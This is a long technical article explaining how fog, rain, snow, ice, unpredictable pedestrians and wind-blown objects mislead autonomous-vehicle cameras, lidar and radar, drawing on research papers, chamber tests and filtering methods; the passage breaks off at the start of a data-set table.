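# Real-World Sources of Distorted Input Data for Autonomous Vehicles: Weather, Slippery Roads, Erratic Pedestrians and Wind-Blown Debris

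## How sensor data becomes a driving decision, and four ways it can mislead

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes with little or no help from a person. Cameras, laser rangefinders, radar and a few simpler instruments supply data about the road many times a second, and the software uses it to set a path and a speed. Ordinary events can make the data misleading: fog, low sun, mud on a lens, ice under the tyres, a pedestrian who turns back halfway across, or a plastic sheet blowing over the carriageway. These events sometimes cause human drivers to crash too, but software can fail in different ways, including in situations a person would handle easily.

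These failures matter in practice because driverless cars now carry the public. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States together more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles in more than two dozen major cities, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports nearly 200 million miles of fully autonomous driving and plans to expand into cities with extreme winters.

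A *distortion* is any event that makes the input mislead the model, whether or not the measurement is wrong. Fog makes the measurement wrong, but when a car slides on ice the measurement is usually still correct.

### What the sensors measure

A camera records how much light of each colour reaches each pixel. It doesn't measure distance, so software has to infer it from size, perspective or the difference between two views. But cameras capture details that lasers and radar cannot, such as the colour of a traffic light or the wording of a sign.

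Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Light takes about 200 nanoseconds to travel 30 metres and back; the unit multiplies the delay by the speed of light and halves the result. Repeating this in many directions produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Lidar emits its own light, so it is as useful at night as by day. Radar times radio waves in a similar way and also compares the frequency of the returning wave with the frequency it sent out. The difference, the Doppler shift, gives the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. Radar generally gives a coarser outline than lidar.

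Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radar units for its sixth-generation system, with overlapping fields of view of up to 500 metres, as well as microphones to detect sirens.

Other instruments measure the motion of the vehicle itself. A wheel-speed sensor measures how fast a wheel turns by counting the teeth of a ring as they pass a magnetic pickup. Multiplying that rate by the tyre's radius gives the car's speed, provided that the tyre rolls without slipping. Inertial sensors measure acceleration along three axes and rotation about three axes, and software adds up these readings to work out how the car has moved. Small errors add up too, so designers correct the result with satellite positioning or by matching the surroundings to a map.

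### From readings to a steering command

A car is travelling at 40 km/h along a city street. Thirty metres ahead a woman stands at the kerb beside a parked van, looking at her phone. A tarpaulin hangs from scaffolding that covers the house opposite.

In the traditional design, the data pass through a chain of separate programs. *Perception* finds and names objects. A neural network draws a box around the woman in the camera image and labels it "pedestrian". The lidar returns a cluster of points at 30 metres that fits the box, and the radar detects no movement there. The software merges these into one list entry: pedestrian, 30 metres ahead, at the kerb, speed zero.

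*Prediction* forecasts where each entry in the list will be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. It might give the woman a 90% chance of staying where she is and a 10% chance of crossing at walking pace. *Planning* then generates candidate paths for the car, scores them for collision risk, legality, comfort and progress, and selects one. Here the best plan might be to slow to 20 km/h before passing her. A controller converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle, new readings arrive, and the cycle repeats.

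In *Safety2Drive*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) contrast this modular design, used by open-source systems such as Autoware and Apollo, with end-to-end systems, in which one deep neural network maps raw sensor data directly to control signals. They object that the modular design may lose information each time one module passes its output to the next. For example, a box labelled "pedestrian" does not record that the woman has begun to lean forward. They add that both designs depend on large and varied training data.

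A drawback of the end-to-end design is that its mistakes can be harder to trace. When a modular car makes a mistake, an engineer can open the log and find that the woman's entry was missing or that her forecast was wrong. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering produces no such record unless its designers build one in.

### A formal frame

Both designs face the same underlying problem, which mathematicians describe as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP).

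The *state*, s, is the true situation on and around the road: where everyone is, how fast they move, what the surface is like. The vehicle has no direct access to it. What it gets is an *observation*, o, the sensors' report at one moment. The two are linked by a probability distribution, O(o|s), which gives the chance of each possible reading when the true situation is s. After the vehicle takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s', drawn from a second distribution, T(s'|s,a). T stands for the *dynamics*, and it includes both how tyres grip and how other people move. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Finally, a *policy* turns the observations so far into the next action. It needs past observations as well as the latest one because a single reading rarely settles what the state is. (A complete POMDP also has a reward, a score that the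 policy tries to maximise.)

An ideal vehicle would hold a belief b(s), a probability for every possible situation, and revise it after each action and reading:

b'(s') ∝ O(o|s') × Σ_s T(s'|s,a) b(s)

The sum projects the old belief forward using the dynamics. The factor O then raises or lowers the probability of each possible situation according to how well that situation explains the new reading. The full calculation is far too large to run for a real street, and a learned policy contains O and T only implicitly, as regularities picked up in training. The formula is still useful because it shows where errors enter. The model's O or T may no longer match the real one, or the true situation may be missing from the model's set of possible situations.

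*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler model, an ordinary Markov decision process, which has no separate term O for observations. Camera images and lidar point clouds are instead part of the state, s. This simplification suits simulation, but it treats both fog and a pedestrian's movement as changes in s. Calling a measurement wrong requires keeping the reading separate from what it measures.

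### The same street, four times

**Fog settles on the street.** This changes only O. The same street now produces fewer lidar returns from solid objects, some false returns from droplets, and a pale camera image. The woman has not moved, and the brakes work as before.

This example uses invented numbers and Bayes' rule. Suppose that in clear air the perception software detects a person at 30 metres 99 times in 100 and reports a person when no one is there 1 time in 100. Before any reading, there is a 20% chance that someone is standing at the kerb. If the software detects no one, that chance falls to about 0.25%, and the car can reasonably keep its speed. If fog cuts the detection rate to 40%, the chance after the same reading is about 13%. A car that still applies the clear-air detection rate underestimates it by a factor of about 50. Fog therefore destroys information that no software can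 restore, and it also causes errors in any model that treats the remaining data as if the air were clear.

Glare and dirt also change O. A mix of sensors helps against all of these problems, because they affect visible light, laser pulses and radio waves differently. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard engineering, told Fortune (2025) that lidar and radar give "an additional safety net". Tesla relies on cameras alone. The commercial dispute over these two approaches is largely about changes in O. A second kind of sensor helps much less when the car's measurements were already right.

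**Ice covers the street.** The sensors correctly detect the woman and the van and measure the distance. The car brakes to pass her at 20 km/h, but if the friction coefficient on the ice is only 0.1, it is still going about 29 km/h when it reaches her. The ice has changed T by reducing the tyres' grip, so the same action in what looks like the same situation leads to a different next state.

If a wheel locks while the car is moving, for example, its speed sensor correctly reads zero, but software that treats this reading as the car's speed will be wrong.

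Winter weather often changes O and T together. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) separates conditions in the air (from a light dusting to a whiteout) from those on the surface (such as snow cover and patches of ice). Waymo says its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and that the car adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. The post gives no figures for how often the software identifies the surface correctly.

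**The woman runs into the road, drops her phone and turns back for it.** The air is clear, the road is dry, and every sensor reports her position correctly throughout. The forecast had two paths for her, waiting and walking across, and she takes neither. T has changed again, this time because people on this street move in a way to which the learned dynamics assign almost no probability.

**A gust tears the tarpaulin loose and carries it across the lane.** The lidar and camera record the sheet's surface and colour as accurately as they would any other object's. But nothing of this kind appeared in training, and perception software with a fixed list of categories has none that fits. The software may label the sheet a pedestrian, making the car brake hard unnecessarily. It may instead discard the sheet as clutter, which is harmless with a tarpaulin but would be dangerous if the object were a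 sheet of plywood.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard for automation terms, gives the example of a driverless vehicle that stops because it detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, identifies the object as an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The assistant had the same images as the software, so the data was not at fault.

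Strictly speaking, only the fog corrupts a measurement, because the readings wouldn't match the street even if everything on it stood still. With the ice, the running woman and the tarpaulin, the readings would match, and the error is in what the model concludes from them.

Fog density and road friction are facts about the world, so they could be counted as part of s. O and T would then never change, and the vehicle would merely be entering an unfamiliar part of the state space. Under either description, the practical question is whether the O and T that training built into the policy still fit the road. Black ice is a harder borderline case because it can look like a wet road. The pixels correctly record the light that reached them but do not contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

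### Distribution shift, chance and ignorance

All four events are examples of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it operates in. The probability of any stretch of driving is the product of the probability of the opening situation, O for every reading, the policy's probability for every action, and T for every step. The term covers such different events because a change in any of these factors changes the data.

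Misleading inputs can look ordinary. A foggy image or a flying tarpaulin may well be an *out-of-distribution input*, meaning one unlike those in the training data. But a photograph of an icy street may resemble thousands of training images of wet streets, and a woman in mid-stride is an ordinary sight even if the sequence of her movements is rare. Software that checks each image separately for strangeness could therefore miss both the ice and the unusual movement.

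Public data sets make the problem worse because much of the driving in them is uneventful. In *Safety2Drive*, Li and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which found that 75% of the validation set of nuScenes, a widely used driving data set, consists of straight-line driving with no interaction. In *Towards Benchmarking*, Li and colleagues call the safety reports of Tesla and Waymo biased, arguing that the systems were evaluated in common, simple scenarios already familiar from training, but they offer no analysis of the companies' mileage to support this. Their underlying point is still sound, since a large total mileage can include very few instances of any one rare event.

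A model can also be uncertain for two different reasons. The first is chance, which statisticians call *aleatoric* uncertainty. Among people who stand at a kerb exactly as this woman does, some will step out and most will not, and the software can't learn which she will do from more training data. This uncertainty is irreducible only relative to what the sensors supply, since a sharper camera that caught the direction of her gaze might reduce it. The second is ignorance, or *epistemic* uncertainty, which arises when the model has been trained on too few similar cases. More training examples of loose tarpaulins would help with that.

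A small calculation separates the two. Train ten copies of a prediction network and show them the woman. Each copy gives a 10% chance that she steps out. Now show them some unfamiliar figure; one copy is certain that it will step out and nine are certain that it will not. The average is 10% both times. In information theory the total uncertainty, or entropy, of that average is 0.47 bits in either case, and it splits into two parts:

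total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each copy + disagreement between copies

All 0.47 bits come from the first term for the woman and from the second for the unfamiliar figure. A planner can prepare for a known 10% risk by slowing down, but when the copies disagree, the 10% results only from averaging their conflicting predictions, and the car has no good forecast to plan with. The method's weakness is that ten copies trained on the same data can all be confidently wrong at once.

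The distinction also changes how to judge the running pedestrian. If a model predicts a 10% chance that such a pedestrian will step out, and one in ten does, the model was right and T has not changed. A departure from prediction here means that people do something more often than the model predicted.

### Two taxonomies from 2025

Two 2025 papers list distortions for researchers to apply when testing driving software. Jingzheng Li of Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing is the lead author of both, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Both also cover deliberate attacks, which are separate from natural events.

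In *Towards Benchmarking*, Li and colleagues define natural distribution shift as driving scenes that were rare in a system's training data, and divide it by origin into three types. Environment noise covers snow, rain, fog and sunlight. Sensor noise covers uniform, Gaussian and impulse noise, which are three patterns of random error in the data. Object noise covers scale, shear, rotation and motion blur. The boundaries between these types are not firm, since the paper's table lists motion blur under object noise but its example photographs put it under sensor noise.

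In *Safety2Drive*, Li and colleagues use a similar scheme. They sort corruptions into weather, sensor and object levels, each corruption with five degrees of severity. They add several that apply only to lidar, such as thinned-out point clouds, missing patches and crosstalk (interference between lidar units). They define corruptions as distortions that can occur in sensor input, which limits the category to changes in O.

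| Event | What changes | Are the readings right? | Environment, sensor and object noise | Weather-, sensor- and object-level corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, glare | O | No | Environment noise | Weather level |
| Dirt on the sensor | O | No | Not listed | Not listed; missing lidar patches come closest |
| Ice | T, through the tyres | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Person departs from forecast | T, through people | Yes | A separate "dynamic" branch | A test scenario, not a corruption |
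| Unfamiliar object | Contents of the state | Yes | In the photographs, not in the list | Not listed |

*Towards Benchmarking* mentions anomalous objects and shows photographs of them, so it is odd that none of its listed operations can produce one. The operations stretch, skew, turn or blur an existing object, so they can distort a car but cannot add something unfamiliar, such as a tarpaulin. Tyre grip is absent for another reason. The paper's dynamic branch lets an experimenter alter T, but mainly to make surrounding vehicles behave dangerously, and the bicycle model it suggests for simulating motion ordinarily assumes that wheels do not slide sideways. *Safety2Drive* lets its users set road conditions when they write a scenario, so they may be able to include ice that way, but ice is not one of the corruptions.

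Some earlier classifications were broader. Li and colleagues describe one by Breitenstein and colleagues that ranged from faulty pixels through changes of weather to scenarios that unfold over time. An unexpected pedestrian would fit in the last group.

The lists do include conditions that can matter a great deal. For *Safety2Drive*, Li and colleagues tested a camera-based detector (YOLOv5) and a lidar-based one (PointPillars) in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, at the middle degree of severity. They scored each on average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. In a scene with a pedestrian crossing, simulated snow lowered the camera detector's score from 0.883 to 0.072, and fog lowered it to 0.285. The lidar detector's score stayed at 0.621 in snow and fell to 0.254 in fog. But in a scene where another car cuts in,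 snow lowered the lidar detector's score from 0.905 to 0.411. Because the effect of snow varies so much between scenes, these results are weak evidence of how lidar performs in real snow. The score also counts only cars, even in the pedestrian scene, so it doesn't show whether either detector found the pedestrian.

The same paper better illustrates changed behaviour with a test of complete driving systems on a sudden pedestrian crossing, for which it lists no corruption such as fog. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor, 1/(1 + Σ c × n), where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is their weight; hitting a pedestrian has a weight of 1. Four systems scored 65, 33.5, 2 and 2 out of 100. TransFuser, which scored 33.5, had a penalty factor of 0.5, the value that one collision with a pedestrian would produce. The two systems that scored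 2 committed no infractions but completed only 2% of the route, which suggests that they barely moved. All four are research models tested in a simulator, not commercial robotaxis.

A perception error doesn't always cause a crash, either. In *Towards Benchmarking*, Li and colleagues describe a gap between errors in a component and their effects on the whole system. For example, a car that misses the woman in one frame but detects her in the next may drive the same way as if it had detected her in both.

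### Automation levels and the operational design domain

Who has to cope with a distortion depends on the level of automation. SAE International defines six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), based on the roles of the person and the system.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed at the same time, and the driver supervises. The system can recognise only some objects and events, so the driver must detect and respond to the rest. At Level 4 the system performs the whole driving task, and nobody on board has to watch the road. It also performs the *fallback*, which means bringing the car to a *minimal risk condition*, for example by pulling over and stopping, if something breaks or conditions become unsuitable. Tesla sells its Full Self-Driving software to car owners as a Level 2 system, while Waymo's robotaxis operate at Level 4 in selected cities.

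The levels describe intended roles, not skill. Under SAE International's definitions, a Level 2 driver who stops paying attention is still the driver.

The difference between Level 2 and Level 4 is large but varies across the four events on the street. A Level 2 driver recognises a tarpaulin at once and may read the woman's intentions better than the software does. Fog and low sun impair the driver's eyes as well as the cameras. The driver may know from the cold morning that the road is icy, even though no image shows it. At Level 4 the software has to handle all of these without a driver. Remote staff can give advice, as with the empty bag, but remote assistance as SAE International defines it does not include driving the car in real time, and it would come too late for someone running into the road.

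Levels 1 to 4 apply only within an *operational design domain*, the places, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. The manufacturer sets this domain. One example in the standard is a system for low-speed traffic on access-controlled motorways, in fair weather and with good lane markings. Level 5 has no such restriction, but SAE International accepts that a Level 5 vehicle might have to pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm, on flooded roads or on glare ice, because a human driver could not manage those conditions either.

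Regulators have begun to follow this division. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), these systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must keep monitoring them once they are on the road. The Korea Herald notes that the rules do not cover driver assistance. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, while an official quoted in The Korea Herald gave January 2027. The forum wrote the same rules into two separate international agreements, which may explain the difference.

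An operational design domain protects well against some distortions but hardly at all against others. An operator can keep its cars off the road when fog or freezing rain is forecast, but it cannot run a city taxi service in a domain without pedestrians or wind. Bad weather can also start during a trip. According to SAE International, a passing change, such as worsening weather or hidden lane lines, does not by itself take the car out of its domain, and the system determines when the change requires fallback. The system has to determine this using sensors that the same weather may be degrading.

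## Rain, fog, snow and dust in the air

Fog, rain, snow and dust put small particles between the sensors and the street, which changes O, the link between the true situation and the sensor readings. The particles weaken a beam of light or radio waves and scatter some of its energy back to the sensor as a false echo. The harm depends largely on the size of the particles compared with the wavelength, so fog that makes lidar unusable can have almost no effect on radar.

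### Fog in a camera image

A water droplet can absorb the light that hits it, turning the energy into heat, or scatter it in a new direction. The extinction coefficient, β, covers both effects, though in fog scattering causes nearly all of the loss of visible light. If β is 0.03 per metre, each metre of fog removes about 3% of the light that enters it, so the share that remains after a distance d is exp(-βd).

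Weather services describe fog by its visibility, which *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) defines in the usual way, as the distance at which 5% of the light remains. The fraction remaining after a distance d is exp(-βd), where β is the fog's attenuation coefficient. Because exp(-3) is about 0.05, visibility is roughly 3/β, and a β of 0.03 per metre means a visibility of 100 metres. Meteorologists call it fog when visibility falls below 1,000 metres.

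Fog adds light as well as removing it. Droplets along the line of sight scatter daylight into the lens, and a longer line of sight contains more droplets. The standard fog equation combines the loss and the gain:

I = J·exp(-βd) + A·(1 - exp(-βd))

Here I is the brightness the camera records at one pixel, J is the brightness it would record in clear air, d is the distance to the object, and A is the brightness of the fog itself. For a nearby object, the first term dominates. As the distance increases, the first term shrinks and the second grows, until the pixel shows only fog.

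Suppose a woman in a dark coat stands against a pale wall, 50 metres from the camera, when visibility is 100 metres. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the coat would measure 20 in clear air and the wall 120, and the fog measures 200. About 22% of the light from the coat and wall gets through the fog (exp(-0.03 × 50) ≈ 0.22), and the fog adds scattered light, so the coat measures 160 and the wall 182. The difference between them falls from 100 to 22, and the whole image is brighter.

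Given β, A and d, software could solve the equation for J and restore the contrast. This would multiply both small differences and the camera's random noise by about 4.5, or by 20 at the limit of visibility. Dehazing can therefore make a foggy picture look much better without recovering a faint figure in the distance.

### Weak echoes and false echoes in lidar

A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, once on the way out and once on the way back. The power that returns from an object at distance r is proportional to

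exp(-2βr)/r²

The r² term applies in any weather, because a surface scatters the pulse in many directions and the receiver catches a smaller share of it from further away. Fog adds the exponential term. For an object at 50 metres in the same fog, exp(-2 × 0.03 × 50) is about 0.05, so the return falls to 5% of its clear-air strength. On a clear day, the same object would have to be about 224 metres away to return so little light. For comparison, the maker of the Velodyne UltraPuck, a common automotive lidar, rates its range at 200 metres for a surface that reflects 80% of the light.

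Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020) point out in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* that a stronger laser would help, but eye-safety rules limit its power. They also note that a wet surface reflects less diffuse light than a dry one. Rain and fog therefore weaken the echo at the target as well as in the air.

Some of the scattered light, called backscatter, travels straight back to the sensor. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) models this by splitting the returning signal into two parts. A "hard target", such as a car, produces a sharp peak at its distance r, reduced by the factor exp(-2βr). The fog is a "soft target" that returns a little light from every distance up to the car. Nearby droplets contribute most because of the 1/r² factor, except right at the sensor, where the laser beam and the receiver's field of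 view do not yet overlap. The fog's echo therefore peaks within the first few metres.

A typical lidar unit searches the returned signal for peaks and passes only the strongest one, two or three to the vehicle's software. If it passes on only one and the fog's peak is higher than the peak from another car, the unit reports a false point a few metres away and misses the car on that pulse.

This mechanism explains an odd pattern in a real recording that Hahner and colleagues examined. False points appeared only on the right side of the road, where open ground lay behind a guardrail. A hill on the left returned a stronger echo than the fog did, but nothing on the open side did. Some units can report the last echo instead of the strongest, which helps because the fog lies in front of the object, but they still found many false points in that mode.

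The kind of error depends on the laser's wavelength. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) compares two lidar units on the same drive through heavy rain. The 905-nanometre unit produced more scattered false points from drops and splashes. The 1,550-nanometre unit, whose wavelength water absorbs strongly, lost much of its point density and signal strength and produced clusters of false points close to the sensor.

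Hahner and colleagues calculate the strength of backscatter from visibility with a fixed formula, which may be too simple. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) calls such a fixed relationship a misinterpretation of foggy weather, because droplet sizes differ between fogs. Two fogs with the same visibility could therefore produce different numbers of false points.

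### Why radar suffers less

Automotive radar usually transmits at about 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets are at most a few tens of micrometres across, roughly a hundredth of that wavelength. Particles much smaller than the wavelength scatter very little, and the amount falls with the fourth power of the wavelength. The same droplets are large compared with the wavelength of lidar light, about 0.9 micrometres, so they scatter it much more. Raindrops measure a millimetre or more, so radar has more trouble with rain than with fog.

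In *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021) estimate that 77 GHz radar loses about 10 decibels per kilometre in heavy rain of 25 mm/h, which leaves a tenth of its power after a kilometre. They estimate losses of about 6 decibels per kilometre for the radar in snowfall of 10 mm/h, and about 35 for 905-nanometre lidar when visibility is below 500 metres. Over the 100-metre round trip to an object 50 metres away, the radar in heavy rain would keep about 79% of its power and the lidar about 45%. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, the lidar would lose about 130 decibels per kilometre.

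Radar's long wavelength also limits its detail. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. A 10-centimetre antenna gives a beam of about 2 degrees, which is 2 metres wide at 50 metres, so a pedestrian can merge with the parked car next to her. The UltraPuck's laser beams are at most 0.2 degrees apart horizontally, or 17 centimetres at the same distance. People also reflect radio waves more weakly than cars do. Zhang and colleagues cite simulations in which backscatter from heavy rain made small targets such as pedestrians harder to separate from the background, although the effect was modest even at 100 mm/h.

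Zhang and colleagues grade the effect of weather on each sensor from 0 (negligible) to 5 (severe), where 3 means perception errors up to 30% of the time. The grades are judgements from a survey of the literature, so they are better for comparing sensors than for predicting error rates.

| Sensor | Light rain (under 4 mm/h) | Heavy rain (over 25 mm/h) | Fog (visibility under 500 m) | Dense smoke or mist (under 100 m) | Snow |
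|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Radar | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Camera | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 while falling, 3 when lying |

Cameras and lidar have the same rating in fog and in dense smoke. Because both fail in these conditions, a car that carries both is less protected in fog than its number of sensors suggests.

### The traces that each kind of weather leaves

Evenly spread fog shortens a lidar's range gradually. In a fog chamber, Li and colleagues pointed the UltraPuck at a dark board 15 metres away and let dense fog slowly clear. The distance readings started far below 15 metres, rose as the fog thinned, and reached the true value when visibility was 77 metres. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues, 2023) describes how the false points form a ring around the sensor when fog surrounds it.

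Rain has far fewer drops than fog, and they are much larger. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Fersch and colleagues in which ordinary rain in the air barely weakened a lidar beam. But very heavy rain can form dense clumps that lidar detects as false obstacles.

A snowflake is large enough to return its own lidar echo, so falling snow produces isolated false points, concentrated near the sensor, where the echoes are strongest. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, counted these points in two sets of recordings from real winter roads. In heavy snowfall in Michigan, snow made up 9% of lidar points on average and 28% at worst. In the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions (CADC) recordings, it made up 7% on average and 21% at worst.

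Traffic also stirs up fallen snow. Zhang and colleagues describe tests in Finland and Sweden in which Jokela and colleagues drove behind another car on snowy ground and found gaps in the point cloud ahead of and behind their vehicle. Zhang and colleagues found similar gaps in the CADC recordings with no car ahead, but snow or meltwater on the sensor's window may have caused those.

Spray can be the most misleading of these because it has a definite shape. A tyre picks up water in its grooves and throws it out behind the wheel, and more water escapes sideways as a wave. According to *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023), this creates a well-defined cloud of mist behind the vehicle, which depends mainly on the vehicle's speed and the depth of the water. In the tests for *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), a lidar-based detector reported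 nonexistent objects inside such clouds. It also lost the vehicle producing the spray when the spray blocked one of the lidar units. The camera-based detector made small false detections around the rear lights and sometimes missed cars, mostly at night.

*Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data* (2023) introduced the SemanticSpray data set, which labels each lidar point in 16,565 scenes as background, vehicle or spray. It contains nearly half as many spray points as vehicle points. The recordings come from an empty airstrip, where the test car followed a small car or a large van at 50 to 130 km/h. *SemanticSpray++* (2024) adds camera and radar labels and gives the distance between the two vehicles as 20 to 30 metres.

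There is much less evidence on dust. Zhang and colleagues found hardly any road tests in sandstorms, and they attribute this to low interest in conditions where people cannot drive either. Li and colleagues mention an older comparison of one radar and two lidars in rain, mist and dust, in which the radar was more robust. The fog equations also apply to dust, with a different β. A plume behind a lorry on a dirt road would probably resemble spray more than fog, because it also has an edge and follows a vehicle.

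### Tests in fog chambers and rain halls

Natural fog rarely stays constant long enough to measure, so researchers produce fog in chambers. Li and colleagues used a 30-metre chamber at Cerema, a French public research institute. They started each test at a visibility of 10 metres and let the fog disperse, which took about ten minutes in one recorded run. The targets stood 5 to 27 metres from the lidar and included boards that reflected 5%, 50% and 90% of the light, a mannequin, a car and two traffic signs. For each target, the team recorded the lowest visibility at which the lidar measured the correct distance.

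Reflectivity mattered most for detection. The lidar fully detected the traffic signs at 15 metres when visibility was 15 metres. On the car, the number plate appeared first and the tyres and windows last. The lower half of the mannequin reflected about as little laser light as the 5% board, and at 15 metres it was barely detectable in 40-metre visibility. A person in dark trousers may therefore disappear from the point cloud while the sign next to her remains, so the number of remaining points is a poor guide to safety.

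Sezgin and colleagues compared lidar, radar and camera in a hall in Ingolstadt, Germany. A white car drove towards stationary sensors from 20 metres away at 15 to 20 km/h, by day and by night, in dry air, in rain of 16 and 98 mm/h, and in fog with a visibility of about 8 metres. The lidar returned about 14,000 ground points in dry conditions, 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog. The researchers suggest that puddles deflected the laser in rain, and that fog droplets stopped it from reaching the more distant ground.

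The radar returned plenty of points from the car in every condition, though fewest in heavy rain. It also detected raindrops, out to about 5 metres in the lighter rain and 11 metres in the heavier. For the camera, Sezgin and colleagues trained the YOLOv5 detector on ordinary road images. In daytime fog, its confidence approached the dry level only when the car was close. At night it often missed the car in all weather conditions, although nearly half of its training images showed night scenes. The car was lit only by its own lamps, so the night test was harsher than conditions on a street with headlights and streetlights.

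For *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024) used the same facility to record an adult dummy with a 77 GHz radar and a 905-nanometre lidar. The dummy stood side-on, as if crossing the road, at eight distances from 3 to 44 metres, and each recording lasted five seconds. The rain again fell at 16 or 98 mm/h, and visibility in the fog was 20 or 6 metres. Fog harmed the lidar far more than the radar, while rain harmed the radar slightly more in relative terms.

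The researchers counted the dummy as detected if the lidar returned an average of at least ten points from it, but they required only one recurring point from the radar. One point shows that something is there and how far away it is, but not that it is a person. Extra radar points can also mislead, because in the heaviest rain the radar returned more points than expected around the dummy out to 15 metres, probably because of the rain.

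Weihmayr and colleagues also checked a standard formula for lidar loss in fog against their measurements, and had to scale the loss down to about a fifth to make it fit. This suggests that range predictions from the formula alone can be very inaccurate for a particular lidar in very dense fog. It doesn't refute the physics, because the correction also compensates for any error in the sensor data they assumed.

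Indoor tests do not reproduce natural weather exactly. Zhang and colleagues report that in a Japanese test chamber, most lidars registered the water from the sprinklers as vertical columns, which natural rain does not form. In the same chamber's fog, lidar could detect a person at 47 metres in the lighter setting and at 13 metres in the denser one, though with very few points to recognise her by at 13 metres. Simulated rain can also be extreme. Results at 98 mm/h describe a cloudburst, since rain above 50 mm/h is rare even in the tropics.

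### Removing false points

Most filters for snow in lidar data remove isolated points, because a snowflake's point usually has no close neighbours, while a solid surface returns many points side by side. The simplest, the fixed-radius outlier filter, counts the other points within a set radius of each point and deletes the point if there are too few.

Filtering out snow by deleting laser points with too few neighbours within a fixed radius works near the car but fails further away, because the beams spread out. Beams that leave the sensor 0.2 degrees apart hit a wall 10 metres away at intervals of 3.5 centimetres, but at 100 metres the intervals are 35 centimetres. A filter that requires at least three neighbours within 20 centimetres keeps the near wall, where a point has ten neighbours in its own row alone, and deletes a lone snowflake, which has none. But it also deletes a van 100 metres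 away, because the points on its side are more than 20 centimetres apart.

Charron and colleagues corrected this by increasing the radius with distance, a method that *SLiDE* (2022) and *Multi-Echo Denoising in Adverse Weather* (2023) summarise. If the radius is 1% of the distance, it is 10 centimetres at 10 metres and 1 metre at 100 metres. A point on a flat surface then has four neighbours in its row at either distance, so the filter keeps the van's points. The larger sphere lets through more snow at long range, but a distant flake seldom returns enough light to be detected. The method is slower than the fixed-radius filter, as *LIORNet* (2026) notes in its review of snow filters.

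A small object far away may return only one or two points, and even a filter whose search radius grows with distance will delete them. *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019) argues that this discards valuable information, especially at higher speeds, and shortens the sensor's range. It also notes that sparseness no longer helps identify false points in dense fog or drizzle, because they lie close together. Other filters delete points with weak echoes, assuming that snow reflects less than solid objects. This fails in heavy snow, according to *DMNR* (2023), and *DSOR* (2021) notes that flakes near the sensor can return strong echoes.

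Learned filters can combine several clues at once. The 2019 method rearranges the point cloud into an image in which each pixel holds a distance and a signal strength, and a neural network marks each pixel as valid or as weather. It needs training data in which someone has labelled every point, and a single sweep can contain 100,000 points. *LiSnowNet* (2022), *LIORNet* and *SLiDE* train without such labels. *SLiDE* uses a network to reconstruct points from their surroundings, and distinguishes snowflakes from points on a wall because snowflakes are harder to reconstruct.

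These filters cannot restore a point that the lidar never delivered. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They built a lidar that stores the complete returning signal before any search for peaks. They recorded 7,527 frames in a car park, with a fog machine between the sensor and up to three vehicles 10 to 20 metres away. The only earlier dataset of this kind from real fog had 13 frames. In the hardest group, where fog reduced the vehicles' echoes to less than 40% of their clear-air strength, the vehicle's echo was among the three strongest peaks for only 34.9% of the beams aimed at it, compared with 65.8% in the moderate group.

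For the remaining beams, nearly two thirds of the hardest group, an ordinary unit that reports three echoes would have discarded the vehicle's echo before any filter ran. The full signal may still contain a trace of the vehicle, and Ikeda and colleagues want others to develop methods to find it. Their recordings do not test whether a car could store and process that much data while driving.

### Results from real roads

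Datasets of real driving in bad weather are still small compared with those from clear days. Seeing Through Fog, also called DENSE, is among the most widely used and covers 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) gives the visibility in its real fog as 20 to 100 metres. *FogDrive* (2026) compares Seeing Through Fog with ACDC, which has only camera images. *RAF* (2026) uses K-Radar, which includes data from a "4D" radar that measures height as well as distance, direction and speed.

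| Data set | Weather | Sensors | Size | Source |
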